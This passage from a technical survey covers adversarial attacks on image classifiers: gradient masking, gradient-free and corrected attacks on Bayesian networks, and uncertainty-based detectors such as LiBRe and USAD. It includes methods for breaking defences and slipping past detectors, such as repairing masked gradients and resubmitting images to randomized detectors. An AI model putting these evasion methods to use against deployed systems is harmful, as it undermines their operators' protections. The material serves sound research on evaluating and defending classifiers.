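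MIM divides the gradient by its L1 norm, so when the gradient is zero, it divides zero by zero. The result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to the accumulated gradient and the image. Adding a tiny constant to the norm prevents this. Momentum can then carry the attack past a zero gradient later in the run, because the accumulated gradient keeps its sign. But the network is usually most confident in the correct class at the first step, when MIM has accumulated nothing, so a zero gradient there leaves the image unchanged.

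The success of a gradient-free attack depends on what the target returns. If it returns logits, a search works normally. Changing a block of pixels might lower the gap between the top two logits from 120 to 119.7, so the attacker keeps the change. The attacker can detect even very small improvements, because 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are less than 0.00001 apart.

If the target returns rounded probabilities, the attacker gets 1, 0 and 0 both before and after the change. Square Attack and SimBA can't detect an improvement unless a change brings the logit gap below about 17, where the correct class's stored probability first drops below 1. NES measures a slope of zero in every direction. Taking logarithms, as ZOO does, helps with a gap of 20 or 50, because the computer still stores the smaller probability. It doesn't help with a gap of 120, because the smaller probability is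 stored as zero, which has no finite logarithm. Rounding to three decimal places removes much more information, since the service then reports 1.000 for any gap above about 7.6.

A decision-based attack is unaffected by the missing gradient because it starts from a misclassified image and requires only the predicted class. The gradient is missing only around the original image, where gradient-based attacks start. When the decision-based attack reaches the boundary, the two largest logits are nearly equal, so even the cross-entropy gradient is intact.

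### Repairing the gradient

An attacker who has the weights can still use gradients. One way is to replace the cross-entropy with the negative of the margin between the logits. In the example, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of the dog logit minus the gradient of the cat logit. The loss doesn't use softmax, so a large gap between the logits doesn't shrink its gradient. Another way is to rescale the logits before applying softmax, as Yu and colleagues do. In the example, dividing them by 100 lowers the correct class's probability to 0.63, which restores the gradient. The attacker uses the rescaled logits to compute the change to the image, then tests the changed image on the original network.

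*Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes Bayesian networks that often gave the correct class a probability of effectively 1, so it uses Carlini and Wagner's margin between logits instead of the cross-entropy.

Vote counting is a case where nobody had added a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a bubble on a US paper ballot was blank or filled in, using images of 40 by 50 pixels. They considered an attacker who compromises a printing company and prints ballots with bubbles that look empty but count as votes. They estimated that a success rate of only 5% could change the result of some elections.

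Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD, Auto-PGD and MIM. On the three convolutional networks, all three attacks left some images correctly classified even with no limit on how much they could change each image. An attacker with no limit could turn an empty bubble into a full one, so the true robust accuracy is zero and any higher figure means that the attack failed. They traced the failure to numerical instability, which made backpropagation return gradients of zero even though the networks had trained to high accuracy. This probably happened because the task is so easy that training can push the two logits very far apart.

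This is direct evidence that MIM's momentum doesn't overcome a zero gradient. Croce and Hein's DLR loss would normally be the remedy, but it divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and a two-class classifier has no third logit. Mahmood and colleagues therefore modified the loss into something close to Carlini and Wagner's margin, and with it a gradient-based attack overcame the masking.

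### A genetic attack on Bayesian networks

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) report the best-known case in this area of a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one. They suspected that the gradient of a Bayesian network's loss carries little information, so they compared PGD with attacks that don't use it.

They obtained their networks with five methods that approximate the distribution over weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most faithful. It draws sets of weights by simulating motion through the space of possible weights, and with enough computation its samples follow the exact distribution. Bayes by Backprop fits a simple distribution, such as an independent bell curve for each weight. VOGN and NoisyAdam fit a bell-shaped distribution by adding noise to the weights during training. SWAG is the closest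 to ordinary training because it fits a bell curve to the weights that such training passes through.

On MNIST, the networks had one hidden layer of 128 to 2,048 units, and the L-infinity budget was 0.1. On FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, they had two hidden layers of 512 to 2,048 units each, and the budget was 0.05. Yuan and colleagues estimated accuracy from 500 test images and ran PGD for five steps with one restart. The genetic attack started with random patterns that changed every pixel by the full budget, then evolved them to lower the probability of the correct class.

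They tried two other attacks. One followed PGD's procedure but estimated the gradient from queries, as ZOO does. The other was a transfer attack, in which they trained an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian network's predictions, ran a gradient-based attack on the imitation, and gave the resulting images to the Bayesian network.

On MNIST, the genetic attack beat PGD for all five methods. The difference was largest for the HMC networks, which stayed about 95% accurate under PGD. The genetic attack was up to 40% more effective against them. Yuan and colleagues explain this figure as the share of images surviving the gradient-based attack on which their own attacks still succeeded, so 40% of the surviving 95% is 38 percentage points. At the other extreme, PGD alone reduced the SWAG networks to about 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

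Results on FashionMNIST were more mixed. The genetic attack again did best against the HMC networks, with an improvement of up to 30%. Against networks trained with the other methods, PGD did best and the genetic attack came a close second. Yuan and colleagues suggest that approximations that need less computation capture the distribution over weights poorly on harder data, so the gradient becomes informative again. They left out CIFAR-10 because they couldn't train accurate networks on it with HMC or Bayes by Backprop.

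The ZOO-style attack did no better than PGD on the MNIST networks from HMC. Both attacks rely on how the loss changes very close to the current image, so they fail if the loss is flat there or the probabilities round to 1 and 0. The genetic and transfer attacks did considerably better than PGD. The genetic attack tries changes of the full size from the start, and the transfer attack gets its gradients from a different network.

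Yuan and colleagues didn't test MIM, so their PGD results have to substitute for it. On MNIST, the genetic attack also beat FGSM. Their PGD attack used only five steps, which is very few. They defend this by pointing out that each step averages gradients over many sampled networks, so the whole attack takes as much computation as 1,000 steps on an ordinary network. But the extra computation only makes each gradient more precise, without letting the attack follow a curved loss any further. Doubling the number of steps would have shown whether five were enough.

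### Why averaged gradients might vanish

Yuan and colleagues based their suspicion on a theoretical argument by Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. The argument assumes that real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are almost always black.

A network that fits the data perfectly has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so the loss has no slope along it. Any remaining slope points off the surface, where no training images constrain the network. For every set of weights with a slope in that direction, there is another set that fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If the Bayesian distribution gives both sets the same probability, averaging over the distribution cancels the slopes.

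Suppose an image has two values and the second is zero in all the training data. One sampled network computes a logit gap of 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 5*x*<sub>2</sub> in favour of the correct class, and another computes 3*x*<sub>1</sub> − 5*x*<sub>2</sub>. The two networks give the same output on every training image. At *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, both give the correct class a probability of 0.95. Each network is sensitive to the second value, but their gradients with respect to it average to zero.

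A larger change to the image can raise the loss even when the gradient there is zero. If the attacker raises the second value to 1, the two networks give probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.12, and the average drops from 0.95 to 0.56. The label stays the same, but the loss rises considerably. An attack that tests full-sized changes would find this increase, which the gradient at the image doesn't show.

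Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) later proved, in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, that the average slope off the surface is zero in an idealized case. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide, that its weights have independent bell-curve distributions before training, that predictions use the exact distribution of the weights after training, and that the surface of real images is flat. They argue that the result should hold approximately on a curved surface if a prediction depends only on nearby training images. They concede that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the ideal, and that the proof covers only gradient-based attacks.

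In their measurements on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the averaged gradient shrank as they included more sampled networks, as expected, while the gradients of the individual networks stayed much larger. But they note that a small gradient isn't enough to stop FGSM, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

### Correcting the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind several claims that Bayesian networks are robust. They found three faults in the code used by Carbone and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues, all of which weaken the attack.

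The simplest case is a double softmax. A Bayesian neural network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. Standard attack software is written for logits, so it applies softmax again. With ten classes, a prediction of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others becomes 0.23 for the correct class and 0.085 for each of the others. The attack therefore uses predictions that are much less certain than the network's own.

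The code also averaged the wrong quantity. If sampled network *t* gives the correct class a probability *p<sub>t</sub>*, the attacker can average the gradients of the separate losses or take the gradient of the loss of the average prediction:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\nabla_x p_t}{p_t} \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x p_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t}$$

The code used the version on the left, which divides each network's contribution by its own probability. If two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the second gets 90 times the weight of the first, even though the attack has already fooled it. The attacker needs to lower the first network's probability, which accounts for almost all of the average prediction of 0.455. The version on the right weights changes in both networks' probabilities equally.

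The third fault was the rounding problem. The networks' logits were so large that the gradient was zero for a large share of the images. To fix this, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 when computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unchanged network. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST before and after they corrected all three faults. The variational networks use Bayes by Backprop.

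| Network | Attack | Reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections may not account for the whole drop. Feng and colleagues' appendix gives a budget of 0.3 for the corrected attack, while the reported figures come from an experiment with a stated budget of 0.1. PGD also ran for 40 steps instead of 15. An attacker who can change each pixel three times as much will fool more images even without the corrections, so the fall from 97.0% to 2.19% combines the effects of the corrections, the larger budget and the longer attack.

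The original figures contain independent evidence that something was wrong. In the same experiment, Bortolussi and colleagues moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. This reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0%, lower than either FGSM or PGD did. FGSM did clearly worse than random noise, as one would expect if many derivatives were exactly zero and the corresponding pixels didn't move. Bortolussi and colleagues took the result as a sign of vanishing gradients, but if the gradients had merely been small, with meaningless signs, FGSM would have done about as well as random noise.

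Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, PGD reduced a convolutional network sampled with HMC to 0.57% accuracy and an ordinary network of the same design to 1.10%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced three kinds of Bayesian network and an ordinary one to between 4% and 6%. At smaller budgets, results depended heavily on training settings, and the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. Because PGD broke every network, Feng and colleagues saw no need to run AutoAttack, which would have added a gradient-free search. They don't dispute the theory for infinitely wide networks, but they do dispute that it explains the reported results.

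Nobody on the other side seems to have answered Feng and colleagues directly. Carbone and colleagues' code page now links to an updated version of the code and experiments. Bortolussi and colleagues' revision of February 2024 replaced the disputed table with results from a different network, with one hidden layer of 512 units. Using HMC on MNIST, this network classified 91.4% of clean images correctly, and 86.4% after a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. They also added Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose usual loss works on logits and so avoids the rounding in softmax, and report that it did little better than FGSM, which counts in their favour. However, the revision still describes FGSM as following an average of separate gradients, the practice that Feng and colleagues criticise.

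Both sets of results may be right, since a network can resist changes of 0.1 and fail at 0.3. Whether Bayesian networks do better than ordinary ones at 0.1 is still disputed. Running the corrected attack on the original networks at 0.1 would largely settle the question.

Yuan and colleagues probably compared their genetic attack with a version of PGD that had the averaging fault. Two of the three researchers also worked on the papers by Carbone and Bortolussi, and they describe each PGD step as estimating the average of the gradients. Their genetic attack correctly used the average prediction. Feng and colleagues cite the study but didn't examine its code, so their findings don't show whether that code also had the double softmax or the zero gradients. PGD succeeded against the SWAG networks, which suggests that it wasn't broken in general, although rounding could still have disabled it on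 networks with larger logits. The genetic attack did find adversarial examples that this PGD missed, but whether it would beat 40 steps of a corrected PGD is unknown.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in networks that aren't Bayesian. They trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Occasionally it picks a label without using those probabilities. Training makes rewarded choices more likely.

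For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% and lowered clean accuracy by only two to three percentage points. Zou and colleagues attribute the improvement to gradients that are smaller and that change direction erratically between points. The erratic direction is the more convincing explanation, because PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the gradient's signs. A small gradient therefore hinders it only if the gradient rounds to zero.

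Zou and colleagues computed adversarial images on a normally trained network with the same architecture, and many of them also fooled the network trained by reinforcement learning. A transfer attack avoids gradient masking because its gradients come from another network, so its success here shows that the 56% overstated the attacked network's robustness.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 36.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. Zou and colleagues report that the combination was also the most robust under transfer attacks and Square Attack. These results are better evidence of a real gain than the Auto-PGD figures, because cross-entropy is the loss most easily affected by gradient masking.

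### What a gradient-free win shows

Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as evidence of gradient masking, since an attacker who has the weights shouldn't do worse than one who can only send queries. The defended CIFAR-10 model Pang2020 fits this rule closely. Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss by more than 50 percentage points, but Auto-PGD with the DLR loss fooled the model on every image.

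When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the network may be masking its gradients, but the evidence is weak if the gradient-based attack is weak. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) presents SignHunter, a gradient-free attack that searches for the signs of the derivatives by divide and conquer. With a number of queries proportional to the number of pixel values, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as FGSM. In experiments it beat FGSM with a fraction of that number, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. These results don't show that all these networks mask their gradients, because FGSM takes a single step and often overshoots, so an attack that checks its progress can beat it even when the gradients are good. A win over PGD or MIM with enough steps is much stronger evidence of masking.

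A gradient-free attack can also win by making many queries. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million per image to beat Carlini and Wagner's attack on ResNet-50. A bug in the gradient-based attack produces the same pattern as masked gradients. Feng and colleagues recommend watching the size of the gradient during the attack and raising the budget to see whether the attack succeeds. If it does, they advise checking for masked gradients. If it still fails, they advise attacking an ordinary network with fixed weights drawn from the Bayesian distribution.

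Masking can also be present when a gradient-free attack does no better than a gradient-based one. ZOO-style probing did no better than PGD on Yuan and colleagues' HMC networks for MNIST, even though the genetic attack showed that many more adversarial examples existed. Bortolussi and colleagues found that ZOO was much less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones, and took this as a sign of robustness to gradient-free attacks. But ZOO estimates the same gradient that gradient-based attacks compute, so a flat or rounded loss defeats it too. Testing for masking therefore requires an attack that fails for different reasons, such as a search with large changes, a label-only attack or images transferred from another network.

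## How a detector turns a classifier's uncertainty into an alarm

*Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis, 2019) divides uncertainty-based detection into three steps. The detector obtains several predictions for the same image, reduces them to one uncertainty score, and compares that score with a threshold.

The operator also chooses what happens when the detector flags an input. The system can refuse to return a label, or it can return the label as usual and alert a person. An attacker can tell from a refusal that the detector has reacted, but not from a silent alert.

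### Why an attack might raise uncertainty

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold, the thin surface that real images fill. Sampled networks should disagree more off this surface, so their disagreement is a rough measure of distance from the training data. Measuring that distance directly works badly because two images can look alike to a person and still differ greatly pixel by pixel.

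The hypothesis can fail in several ways. One is that an adversarial image may lie on the surface. Malinin and Gales point out that some natural-looking images sit close to a boundary between classes, and that every classifier gets some of them wrong. If an attacker moves an image to such a place, the detector has nothing unusual to find.

Sampled networks may also agree far from the data, since training doesn't force them to differ there. Smith and Gal looked for such places by compressing MNIST digits to two numbers each, turning points on the resulting plane back into images, and measuring a dropout network's uncertainty about them. The uncertainty looked sensible near the real digits, but farther out there were holes where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense, such as a garbled shape it classified as a 2.

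Another problem is that some attacks, such as MIM, keep altering the image after the label changes, which can leave the classifier with very high confidence in the wrong class.

### Six uncertainty scores

Suppose *T* sampled networks each assign probabilities to *K* classes. Let *p<sub>t,k</sub>* be the probability that network *t* gives to class *k*, and let *p̄<sub>k</sub>* be the average over the networks. Several of the scores use entropy:

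$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log *K*, when all *K* classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for 1,000.

| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, subtracted from 1 | $1 - \max_k \bar{p}_k$ | A weak top class |
| Predictive entropy | $H(\bar{p})$ | Any spread in the averaged prediction |
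| Expected entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Doubt within each network |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Disagreement between networks |
| Softmax variance | $\frac{1}{KT}\sum_k \sum_t (p_{t,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$ | Disagreement between networks |
| Feature variance | $\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2$ | Disagreement before the output layer |

In the last formula, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the list of values, or features, that network *t* computes in a late hidden layer, and *h̄* is the average of *h<sub>t</sub>* over the networks. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses this score partly because it also suits systems without a softmax output, such as some face recognition systems.

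Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, which measure two kinds of uncertainty. Expected entropy is high for an ambiguous image, such as a badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The networks should all give similar, uncertain predictions for that digit, however much they have learned. An unfamiliar image should instead make the networks disagree, which raises mutual information. Only this disagreement suggests an attack, at least if the off-surface hypothesis is right.

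Smith and Gal illustrated the difference by blending pairs of MNIST digits. Averaging the pixels gave something like a double exposure, which resembled no real digit. Averaging the digits' compressed versions gave a plausible digit halfway between the two. Predictive entropy rose for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures. A detector that uses predictive entropy will therefore raise false alarms on ambiguous clean images.

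But disagreement isn't always the better sign of an unfamiliar image. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained networks on one image collection and tested how well various scores picked out images from another. A disagreement score came first in only one of 16 pairings, and scores like predictive entropy generally did better. With blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, disagreement worked better at intermediate levels of corruption and about equally well at the highest. The changes to the data were accidental, so these experiments test the general idea but not its use against an attacker.

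### Three cases with two networks

Two sampled networks and two classes are enough to show how the scores differ.

| Predictions of the two networks | 1 − maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
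| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each network gives one class a high probability, but the class differs between networks. Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325, and the difference of 0.368 is the mutual information. The average is the same in the middle row, so predictive entropy can't distinguish the two cases. Mutual information can, because it is lower in the middle row, where every network gives the classes similar probabilities.

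Suppose the bottom row comes from an adversarial image whose correct label is the second class. Both networks then assign 99% probability to a wrong class. A clean image can easily produce the same predictions, and any score computed from the predictions alone would be the same for both images. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would therefore flag the clean image too.

Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative. If the averaged prediction is (0.99, 0.01), mutual information is at most 0.056, whatever the individual networks predict. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough therefore also keeps this disagreement score low, even without targeting it.

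Feature variance doesn't have this limit. Suppose the networks share an output layer that adds two features to get the gap between the logits. One network computes features of 3.6 and 1, and the other computes 1 and 3.6. Both gaps are 4.6, so both networks give the first class a probability of 0.99, and every disagreement score based on outputs is zero. The feature variance is still 6.76, because the networks compute different features that add up to the same gap.

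Softmax variance began as an improvised score, but Smith and Gal explain why it behaves much like mutual information. Replacing log *p* in the formula for mutual information with its simplest approximation, *p* − 1, gives *K* times the softmax variance. For the top row of the table, this is 0.32, while the exact mutual information is 0.368.

The approximation is poor for small probabilities, so mutual information and softmax variance can rank images differently. Mutual information is more sensitive to small disagreements about an unlikely class. For example, predictions of (0.98, 0.02) and (1, 0) have a mutual information of 0.0070 and a softmax variance of 0.0001. Predictions of (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) have a lower mutual information, 0.0008, but a higher variance, 0.0004.

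### Where the several predictions come from

Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at prediction time, is the simplest source of differing predictions. Each pass uses a different random subset of units and so acts as a different network. Smith and Gal used 20 passes per image. Because all the passes share one set of trained weights, the resulting networks tend to be variations on a single solution. That may be why their dropout network was confident in some regions away from the training data.

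Sheikholeslami and colleagues add random sampling to an already trained network. In each layer, their detector keeps a random sample of units and rescales the weights so that the layer's average output stays the same. For each image, it chooses the sampling probabilities that minimize the uncertainty. They expect this to lower the uncertainty of clean images more than that of adversarial ones, whose predictions should be less stable. They have no proof of this and rely on experiments.

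A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Because the networks can reach quite different solutions, their disagreement is usually more informative than that of dropout passes. Schweighofer and colleagues call ensembles the de facto gold standard for approximating a Bayesian average. Smith and Gal used a small ensemble of dropout networks, which filled some of the holes on their map.

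With variational methods such as Bayes by Backprop, the detector draws a new set of weights for each pass from a simple distribution fitted to the exact posterior. Fitting heavily penalises this distribution for covering weights that are improbable under the posterior, so the distribution often concentrates around one solution and understates the uncertainty.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most faithful of these methods, produces a set of weight settings that the detector can store and use like an ensemble. Smith and Gal describe Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling methods, which include HMC, as difficult to scale to large datasets. Even perfect samples wouldn't guarantee detection, since networks drawn from the exact distribution can still agree on a wrong label.

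### One pass instead of many

A Prior Network describes the spread of possible predictions directly, so it needs only one pass. Its output is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The network computes a positive number *α<sub>k</sub>* for each class, and *α*<sub>0</sub> is their sum. The averaged prediction and the expected entropy then have exact formulas:

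$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{expected entropy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \left[\psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \psi(\alpha_k + 1)\right]$$

Here *ψ* is the digamma function, which standard software can compute. Subtracting the expected entropy from the predictive entropy gives the mutual information without sampling.

A larger *α*<sub>0</sub> means the network is more certain about the class probabilities. With two classes, outputs of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an averaged prediction of (0.5, 0.5). The first output corresponds to an unfamiliar image: every split between the classes is equally likely, and the mutual information is 0.193. The second corresponds to a familiar but ambiguous image. The split is almost certainly close to even, so the mutual information is only about 0.0025.

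A Prior Network learns when to be uncertain from its training images. Malinin and Gales trained theirs to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution, centred on the right class, for CIFAR-10 images, and a flat one, with every *α<sub>k</sub>* equal to 1, for images from CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. But CIFAR-100 contains natural photographs, which teach the network little about inputs that are close to natural images but aren't natural themselves. Malinin and Gales therefore trained a second version to give flat outputs for FGSM images as well. Because its training included one kind of attack, its results don't show how well uncertainty detects attacks when a network hasn't been trained on any.

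Evidential networks also output a Dirichlet distribution in one pass. The network computes a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and adding 1 gives *α<sub>k</sub>*. If the evidence is zero for every class, the distribution is flat. A common uncertainty score is *K*/*α*<sub>0</sub>, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when ten classes have 90 units of evidence in total. These networks are usually trained without out-of-distribution examples, so their training doesn't directly teach them to assign little evidence to an adversarial image.

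### LiBRe

Deng and colleagues designed LiBRe, short for Lightweight Bayesian Refinement, to give an existing classifier the benefits of an ensemble with a fraction of the computation. For ImageNet, they make 20 copies of the last block of layers in a trained ResNet-50. The copies share the earlier layers and the output layer. They then fine-tune the network for six passes through the training data.

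The 20 copies start out identical, so training has to make them differ. Deng and colleagues assign each training image to a randomly chosen copy, and only that copy learns from it at that step. They choose a copy for each image because using one copy for a whole batch would make the updates to the shared layers erratic. The detector's score is the variance of the 20 sets of features.

Separate training alone doesn't ensure that the copies will disagree about adversarial images. Deng and colleagues therefore add random noise to the training images and reward the copies for disagreeing about the noisy versions. Each pixel value changes by a random amount between −*ε*<sub>train</sub> and *ε*<sub>train</sub>, where *ε*<sub>train</sub> itself varies from 8/255 to 32/255. For two randomly chosen copies *a* and *b*, training increases

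$$\min\left(\lVert h_a - h_b \rVert_2^2,\; \gamma\right)$$

where *h<sub>a</sub>* and *h<sub>b</sub>* are their features for the noisy image. The cap *γ* stops the copies from drifting apart without limit. Deng and colleagues set it to 0.5 for ImageNet, because clean images usually had a feature variance below 0.5. By their own formula, however, copies whose squared distances are all 0.5 have a feature variance of only 0.25. The training objective alone therefore doesn't push noisy images above the clean range.

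Deng and colleagues argue that uniform noise covers every kind of attack because it could produce any change within an L-infinity budget. But a random draw has essentially no chance of matching the pattern of signs that FGSM or MIM computes across a whole image, so detecting attacks depends on the copies generalising from random noise to carefully chosen changes. The extra training also moves the network away from a true Bayesian average, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, so high uncertainty in LiBRe is partly a trained response to noise.

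### Setting the threshold

To target a 5% false positive rate with 2,000 clean images not used in training, the operator sets the threshold just below the 100th highest score. This requires no adversarial images, so the operator doesn't have to guess the attack.

The right threshold depends on the uncertainty measure, the number of classes, the number of sampled networks and the quality of the incoming images. A threshold of 0.3 for mutual information can't be reused for predictive entropy, and one chosen for ten classes won't suit 1,000. Mutual information estimated from *T* networks can't exceed log *T* and tends to rise as *T* grows, so an operator who calibrates with 20 networks and then uses five to save time will flag fewer images of every kind. If the incoming images are darker or blurrier than the calibration images, the false positive rate will change even without an attack.

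Random sampling makes the detector's decision random for images near the threshold. Suppose the detector samples new weights on each query and flags a particular adversarial image 70% of the time. An attacker who submits the image five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. Reusing the same sampled weights prevents this, but gives a query-based attacker consistent replies to learn from.

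A single upper threshold misses attacks that make the classifier unusually certain. Malinin and Gales suggest a rule with two limits, which flags an image if its score *U* is too far from a central value *c* in either direction:

$$|U - c| \ge \beta$$

With *c* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.25, the detector flags scores of 0.05 or lower and 0.55 or higher. False alarms can now come from both ends, so a 5% rate might be split into 2.5% at each, which makes the detector less sensitive to high uncertainty than before. The rule also works badly if most clean images already score near the lowest possible value, as they do when a classifier is sure about them.

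### Testing a batch of queries

In June 2026, Zhou, Tian and colleagues introduced *USAD* (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), a detector that checks a batch of images together. It tests whether the batch and a reference set of clean images could have come from the same source. Because it uses one ordinary network, it bases "uncertainty" on two properties of the features just before the output layer, rather than on disagreement between sampled networks.

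One of USAD's measures is how widely the features spread across the batch. It calculates the similarity of every pair of images on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the average from 1. If the average similarity is 0.6 among the clean images and 0.3 among the queries, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The test value is the squared difference, 0.09. Because of the squaring, an unusually narrow spread counts as much as an unusually wide one, which could help detect attacks that push many images to the same confident prediction.

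The other property is sensitivity to noise. USAD makes 200 copies of each image, adds slight random noise to each copy (typically about one level out of 255 per pixel value), and records how the features vary together. It then compares these patterns between the queries and the reference images. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to react more strongly because they tend to lie near decision boundaries. This explanation fits attacks that stop at the first wrong label better than it fits MIM, which can move an image well past the boundary.

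USAD combines the two test values, allowing for how they vary together on clean data. To set the threshold, it mixes the queries with the reference images, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the combined value, 100 times in all. If the queries are clean, shuffling makes no real difference, so the original value should seldom stand out. USAD raises an alarm if the original value exceeds about 95% of the shuffled values. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% per batch, provided the reference images represent normal traffic, so a harmless change in the traffic can also set off the alarm.

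Detection rates for batches can't be compared with rates for single images. Suppose an attack raises an uncertainty score by half a standard deviation, and the scores follow bell curves. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector that judges single images catches about 13% of the attacked ones. Averaging the scores over a batch of 50 attacked images raises the detection rate to 97%, because the random variation mostly cancels while the shift remains. If only ten of the 50 are attacked, the rate is about 17%. Zhou and colleagues' main experiments used batches made up entirely of successful adversarial images, which are the easiest to detect.

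An alarm also doesn't show which images were attacked. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images by their contribution to the test value, but the guaranteed false alarm rate applies only to the batch as a whole. They present USAD as a monitor that can trigger closer checks, not as a replacement for detectors that test each image.

### What the methods cost to run

Most of the cost comes from obtaining several predictions. Once the detector has them, calculating entropy or variance takes almost no time.

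| Method | Extra training | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax output | None | One pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 samples | None if the network already uses dropout | Up to 20 passes |
| Deep ensemble of *C* networks | *C* − 1 more networks | *C* passes |
| Variational network or HMC, *T* samples | A Bayesian training method | *T* passes |
| Prior Network or evidential network | A different training objective | One pass |
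| LiBRe | Six epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet | One pass through the shared layers, then 20 copies of the last block |
| USAD | None | One pass, plus 200 for the noisy copies |

Dropout can take less computation than 20 full passes. Smith and Gal used it only near the end of their network, so the earlier layers gave the same result every time and needed to run only once. LiBRe saves computation the same way and also runs its 20 copies in parallel. On a batch of 32 ImageNet images, Deng and colleagues found LiBRe only slightly slower than the original network and much faster than dropout or variational inference applied to the whole network.

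Zhou and colleagues timed USAD with 50 queries and 50 reference images. The full test took 0.132 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.772 seconds on ImageNet, or about 3 and 15 milliseconds per query. The noise test took nearly all of that time. Measuring the spread alone took about 0.016 seconds on either dataset, so an operator could measure it continuously and run the noise test only on suspicious traffic.

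## How well uncertainty detects fast gradient and momentum iterative attacks

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector uses FGSM or MIM only to raise the classifier's loss, so any change in the classifier's uncertainty is a side effect. Uncertainty can rise or fall, and an attack that stands out clearly by one uncertainty score can look more normal than a clean photograph by another.

### Early successes and a correction

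In 2017 Ambrish Rawat and colleagues tested four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST digits and reported that several uncertainty scores detected adversarial images. Feng and colleagues point out that the test included only one attack, FGSM. In 2018 Smith and Gal tested a dropout version of ResNet-50 on photographs of cats and dogs, using both FGSM and an iterative attack. They concluded that mutual information in particular could help detect attacks.

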